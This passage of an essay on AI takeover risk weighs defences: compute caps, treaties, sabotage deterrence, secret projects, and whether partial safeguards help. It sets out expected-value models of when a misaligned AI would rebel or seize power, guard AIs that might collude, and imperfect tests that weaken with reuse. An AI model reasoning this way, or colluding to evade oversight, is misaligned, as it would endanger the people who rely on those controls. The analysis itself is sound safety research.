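| 1,000 times | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

Making the cap ten times stricter adds only 2.2 years at the 8-month rate. Slowing research into better methods helps more when the cap is already strict, because doubling the halving time doubles every figure in the column. A durable agreement would therefore have to limit research as well as training, or keep lowering the cap.

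### Laws, treaties and sabotage

Voluntary limits do not bind companies that decline them. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch. Amodei now wants a national law that would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects disputes about risk that nobody can yet settle scientifically.

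An American law limiting capabilities research would not bind companies in China. But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, extra chips can increasingly do what extra researchers would. If American companies limited capabilities research to 15 percent of their computing power, they would still be using about 1.35 times China's total (9 × 0.15). Parrack acknowledges that this comparison could mislead if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

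Slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models, and may steal weights or research methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that less capable American models would leave less to copy. This effect lasts only while Chinese developers are behind and still depend on copying.

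Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time is needed. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and seems to think a slowdown of about that length could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build a superintelligence safely. If so, China has to slow down too, and he wants the United States to pause first and then try very hard to negotiate.

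Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement to slow the growth of AI capability. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could still use today's safe applications. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they are used. Large projects are hard to hide because they use so much power. A hundred thousand chips that draw a kilowatt each need 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Research is easier to hide, since a new training method may fit on a few pages.

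*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with covert cyberattacks at first and perhaps eventually physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. Each state would rely on its own spies, hackers and satellites to detect attempts by others.

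A threat of sabotage must be very credible to deter a state if the prize for winning is large. If a state values winning at ten times what it would lose through sabotage, and sabotage succeeds with probability p, the state is deterred only when 10 × (1 − p) is less than p, so p must be above about 91 percent. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they cannot show that a company has switched existing chips from serving customers to automated research. A state that carried out sabotage by mistake might also start a war over an ordinary product. Inspections reduce the risk of both missed projects and mistaken attacks, which is a strong argument for combining deterrence with some kind of agreement.

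### Secret projects

A secret project becomes easier to run as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,600 in four years. Those chips would draw 1.6 megawatts, which is much easier to hide among ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips, or have started tracking them while nearly all chips were still in large data centres.

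A secret project would also start from whatever abilities the world had when development stopped. In the earlier example, each doubling of ability took 75 percent as long as the one before. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after four doublings and that a secret project can keep up that pace. The doublings would take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months.

| When development stops | Time a secret project needs |
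|---|---|
| Before the first doubling | 33 months |
| After one doubling | 21 months |
| After two doublings | 12 months |
| After three doublings | 5 months |

A real secret project would probably be slower, because it would have fewer chips and people. But each doubling that the world allows before stopping leaves inspectors less time to find the project.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not asking for the slowdown itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that unless people lay this groundwork in advance, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. If an inspection system takes 18 months to set up and work on it begins only when development stops, the inspectors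 in the example would be ready in time after one doubling but not after two.

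## Whether a partial defence is worth having

Most defences lower an adversary's chance of success without removing it. An inspection system that finds nine in ten secret projects still misses one, and a spending limit doesn't stop an AI from persuading somebody else to pay. People disagree about whether such partial protection is worth anything, and a few argue that it makes matters worse.

### An AI that weighs its chances

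Carlsmith argues that restricting an AI's options "isn't all or nothing". A superintelligence may have a way to seize power and still not try because the attempt is too likely to fail.

Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears prison and how happy she is in her job.

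Suppose, for illustration, that the AI values successful rebellion at 1, failed rebellion at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.6. If rebellion succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p, so the AI rebels only when p is above 0.6. A defence that cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5 still leaves the AI an even chance of winning, but the AI now does better by cooperating.

If failure is worth f and cooperation c, the AI rebels only when

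p > (c − f) / (1 − f).

| Value of cooperation | Value of failure | AI rebels if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.6 | −1 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |

People can raise the threshold by making cooperation more attractive or failure more painful. Carlsmith favours the first and is very wary of the second, for moral and practical reasons.

A defence that cuts p, the AI's chance of winning if it rebels, from 0.9 to 0.7 may not stop it from rebelling, but the rebellion would then fail 30 percent of the time instead of 10. Since nobody knows how much an AI would value cooperation, suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability that the AI rebels is then p, and the probability that it rebels and wins is p × p. Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore lowers the risk of a successful rebellion from 81 to 25 percent, a much bigger improvement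 than the defence's direct effect alone.

A defence that lowers an AI's chance of winning also reduces how much people must offer it to cooperate. Suppose a share s of the world's resources is worth √s to the AI, so the first few percent matter to it most. If it could win with probability 0.9, people would have to offer it more than 81 percent of everything. At 0.5 they would have to offer more than 25 percent, and at 0.1 more than 1 percent. If the AI also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that people will break their promise, the offer needed at 0.5 rises from 25 percent to about 39 percent. Carlsmith thinks the amount required could be a serious obstacle with AIs that have long-term goals and always want more resources.

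The classic arguments for AI takeover leave out most of this arithmetic because they assume that the AI would almost certainly win. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has done so. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that even a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip would make this plan less appealing. If the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists, taking over the world can raise that probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

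One commenter on that post thinks cooperation would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would barely overlap with ours and people could not credibly promise it a share of the future. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, a 1 percent chance of winning is enough for the AI to rebel, so a defence makes rebellion fail more often but doesn't deter it. Another commenter replies that an AI could earn a great deal by lawfully selling its services, while a war would be destructive and other AIs might fight on the opposing side. They disagree mostly about what trained AIs will want, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

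However, a deterred AI still has the same goals and may only be waiting for a better chance. Either the defence has to improve as the AI does, or people have to use the time the defence gives them.

### Weaker AIs that can help

A defence that could never contain a superintelligence may still contain the less capable AIs that come before it. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" of capability, where AIs can greatly improve people's safety but cannot take power from them, given the defences in place. Better defences widen this range.

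Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety work at 50 points on some scale of ability, could overcome today's defences at 60, and gains 2 points a month. People then have five months of powerful and fairly safe help. If they strengthen the defences to withstand AI of up to 70 points, they have ten months. In that time AIs could verify critical software, prepare countermeasures against engineered diseases, or design ways for rival countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Some of this work would strengthen the defences beyond 70 points, and people could then safely use a stronger AI to improve them again.

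The same AIs also speed up capabilities research. If that doubles the pace to 4 points a month, the ten months shrink to five. Partial defences therefore work much better alongside pauses and caps. Carlsmith thinks a limited amount of restraint may do the most good inside the sweet spot. Before it, AIs are less able to help, and after it, they can already overpower people. But he thinks people are right to be sceptical of any developer who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop just before reaching them.

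Yudkowsky and Soares object that the weaker stages teach people little about the dangerous one. They say that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, and compare relying on such tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they do not make clear why they expect such a sharp difference. They would be right if ability jumped sharply between one model and the next, but if it rises in small steps, each generation can help people prepare for the next.

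Even if AI advances in gradual stages, whether people make good use of them depends on companies. Companies could put the AIs from each stage to work on the next model instead of on safety, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

### Not knowing how strong the adversary will be

People have to choose defences before they know what they will face. In this invented example, they consider three possible adversaries.

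| Adversary | Probability | Its chance of success without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Strong | 35% | 90% | 60% |
| Overwhelming | 25% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average | | 80% | 50% |

The defence cuts the overall risk from 80 to 50 percent, even though it does nothing against the overwhelming adversary. The argument that it is futile holds only if one is nearly certain of facing that adversary. Even for somebody who was 90 percent sure of it, and divided the rest equally between the other two, the defence would cut the risk by 4 percentage points, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

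Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be overwhelming if progress were very fast. But he points out that many slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, including earlier models at the same company, and their work would have changed how easy the world was to take over.

The same reasoning applies to incentives. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because doing so would not be in their interests. She expects incentives to restrain a more capable agent for a narrower range of values, but still for some range. Only evidence can settle how wide that range is.

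This calculation compares having the defence with not having it, so it is not a reason to build the AI. If people can decline to build it, they should compare the remaining 50 percent risk with the risk of declining, which may be far smaller. The probabilities in the table also depend on what people do, because every further increase in capability makes the bottom row more likely.

### The climber and the chalk

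Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can be worse than useless. A rock climber who is certain to fall has got four feet off the ground and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling. If you refuse, she breaks a few bones, and if you hand it over, she may die. They make the same argument about AI from four premises:

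1. A safety failure is certain. They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. A first failure can be expected to do more harm if AI has become more powerful by then.
3. AI can be expected to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

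It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

They give three reasons for the first premise. Safety depends on people and devices that make mistakes. Near-perfect safety gets harder to improve, whereas destruction needs no precision. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead. These are good reasons to expect failures, but eventual failure is certain only if the risk doesn't fall too quickly. A steady 10 percent chance of disaster each year adds up to 99.5 percent over 50 years. If the yearly chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the total never gets above about 19 percent.

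People could also decide not to build very powerful AI, an option Cappelen and colleagues mention among the replies that deserve more work. Whether people would do this is a question about human behaviour, unlike the partly technical question of how fast the risk can fall.

The argument can still hold if failure is likely rather than certain. Suppose that without a defence a disaster is certain to kill 10,000 people, while with it there is a 20 percent chance of one that kills a million. The defence raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 200,000. A defence that makes failure a hundred times deadlier is worth having only if it also makes failure more than a hundred times less likely.

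The second premise is right for many kinds of failure, but damage also depends on what the AI can reach. An AI that is twice as capable does not necessarily do twice the damage if it has the same spending limit and people can still cut its power. Cappelen and colleagues accept something close to this. They imagine fixing handles to the rock, which would let the climber get higher but also let her grab them to slow her fall, and agree this could be a great idea. Many proposed AI defences are more like the handles than the chalk.

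The third premise is true of a measure whose main effect is to let a company carry on to a bigger model. It is false of a cap on capabilities research if the cap holds, because AI is then weaker at any given date than it would otherwise have been, and may never become capable enough for a failure to be fatal. The premise is doubtful for a tripwire that makes the company stop. If the company soon resumes with a stronger model, though, the premise is true of the tripwire too.

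The fourth premise is hard to reject, but one has to count all the consequences, not just those of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give a good example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack is the one on the town, which kills fifteen times as many people, yet you have clearly done the right thing. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that an early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one.

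The comparison with climbing is weakest here. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but after an early AI disaster the chips, the methods and probably the weights would still exist, and developers could resume close to where they left off. Without the defence, the world might then suffer both the small disaster and the large one. The argument works only if the early disaster frightens people into stopping or becoming much more careful. That is plausible, since OpenAI paused training and tightened its rules after the incidents of 2026. But those incidents fell far short of 10,000 deaths, so people can evidently learn something from failures without letting a disaster happen first.

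### False confidence

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and become dangerous sooner. This worry is more practical than the one about inevitable failure, and it applies even to defences that work.

Suppose a defence cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent for each project, but people feel safer and run five projects instead of one. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent, slightly more than the original 20 percent. Overestimating the defence is worse. A company that rejects any risk above 5 percent would cancel a project with a 20 percent risk. If a defence lowers the risk to 10 percent but the company believes it is 1 percent, the company goes ahead, and the defence has raised the risk from zero to 10 percent.

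Repeated testing can produce this kind of error. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes using several imperfect checks, which it calls bumpers, and trying again whenever a model fails one. According to the post, about half a dozen could probably be set up so that no model of the relevant ability could subvert all of them at once. But the post also says that the approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that reusing the same tests many times will start to undermine them. If a test catches a bad model 90 percent of the time and a developer tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Someone told only that the final version passed a 90 percent reliable test would badly misjudge the risk.

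Whether a partial defence does harm in this way depends on what people would have done without it. OpenAI ran capable models in tests it did not monitor, so at least one company has gone ahead when a defence was missing. Adding the defence in that situation is a clear gain. But Anthropic delayed a training run partly to improve its security, which suggests that a missing defence can also hold a company back. These two cases, both from 2026, don't reliably show which is more common.

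The remedy is to keep the defence and be honest about how strong it is, because any project that goes ahead without it would be more dangerous. A developer can publish the estimated failure rate and the number of versions it tried, and somebody other than the developer can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This works only if people pay attention to the numbers when a valuable product is waiting for release.

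### If only a superintelligence could stop a superintelligence

Carlsmith thinks that heavily restricting a superintelligence will probably take roughly as much intelligence as it has itself, because it could use superhuman strategies. The strongest version of this idea is that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent, which would make human preparations irrelevant. The AIs brought in to stop it would also be a danger, since they might join it or each separately stop taking instructions from people.

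The incentive calculation gives some idea of how much helpers could achieve. Suppose an AI would have a 0.9 chance of winning unopposed, but now needs three guard AIs to join it, each of which is 80 percent likely to agree. If the guards decide independently, its chance falls to 0.9 × 0.8³, or 0.46. If cooperation is worth 0.6 to the AI, it does not rebel, because 0.46 is lower. But if the guards are copies of one model, they will probably all agree or all refuse. Its chance is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so it rebels. Guards trained by different companies with different methods are therefore more useful than copies. Each guard is also one more AI that could rebel. If each of the four AIs has an independent 5 percent chance of rebelling on its own, the chance that at least one does is about 19 percent.

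Taken literally, the hypothesis is false. A one-time pad can keep a message secret from a superintelligence without another superintelligence's help. Carlsmith allows for such cases, where defence is so much easier than attack that a weaker mind can hold off a stronger one. He lists other sources of help that are not dangerous agents, including AIs with no goals or only short-term ones, tools with properties people can verify, and humans with the power and infrastructure they already have. He is also unsure how much advantage one superintelligence would have over a large number of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

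A weaker version could still be true. A superintelligence that cannot read one message can try something else, and perhaps only an equally capable system could block everything it might try. This is a factual question, but nobody can test it without a superintelligence, so the evidence will come late. It is also uncertain whether the AI helpers would collude. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to leave humans out of any deal they make with one another, while Kraus argues that alignment may not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

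If the weaker version is true, people would need to do their part earlier, while they can still decide whether to build the first superintelligence, which AIs to place around it, and how differently to train them. Carlsmith says people should be very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on robustly restricting a full superintelligence. He would rely on restrictions mainly for weaker AIs, and only temporarily. He also wants a mature science of shaping AIs' motivations well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

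Some people think AI cannot safely help to develop that science. Carlsmith says the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that ordinary human researchers aren't capable of developing it either, and that the world needs a long halt while people find ways to enhance human intelligence. Their plan avoids the danger of relying on untrustworthy AI, but it requires governments to maintain the halt for as long as the enhancement takes.
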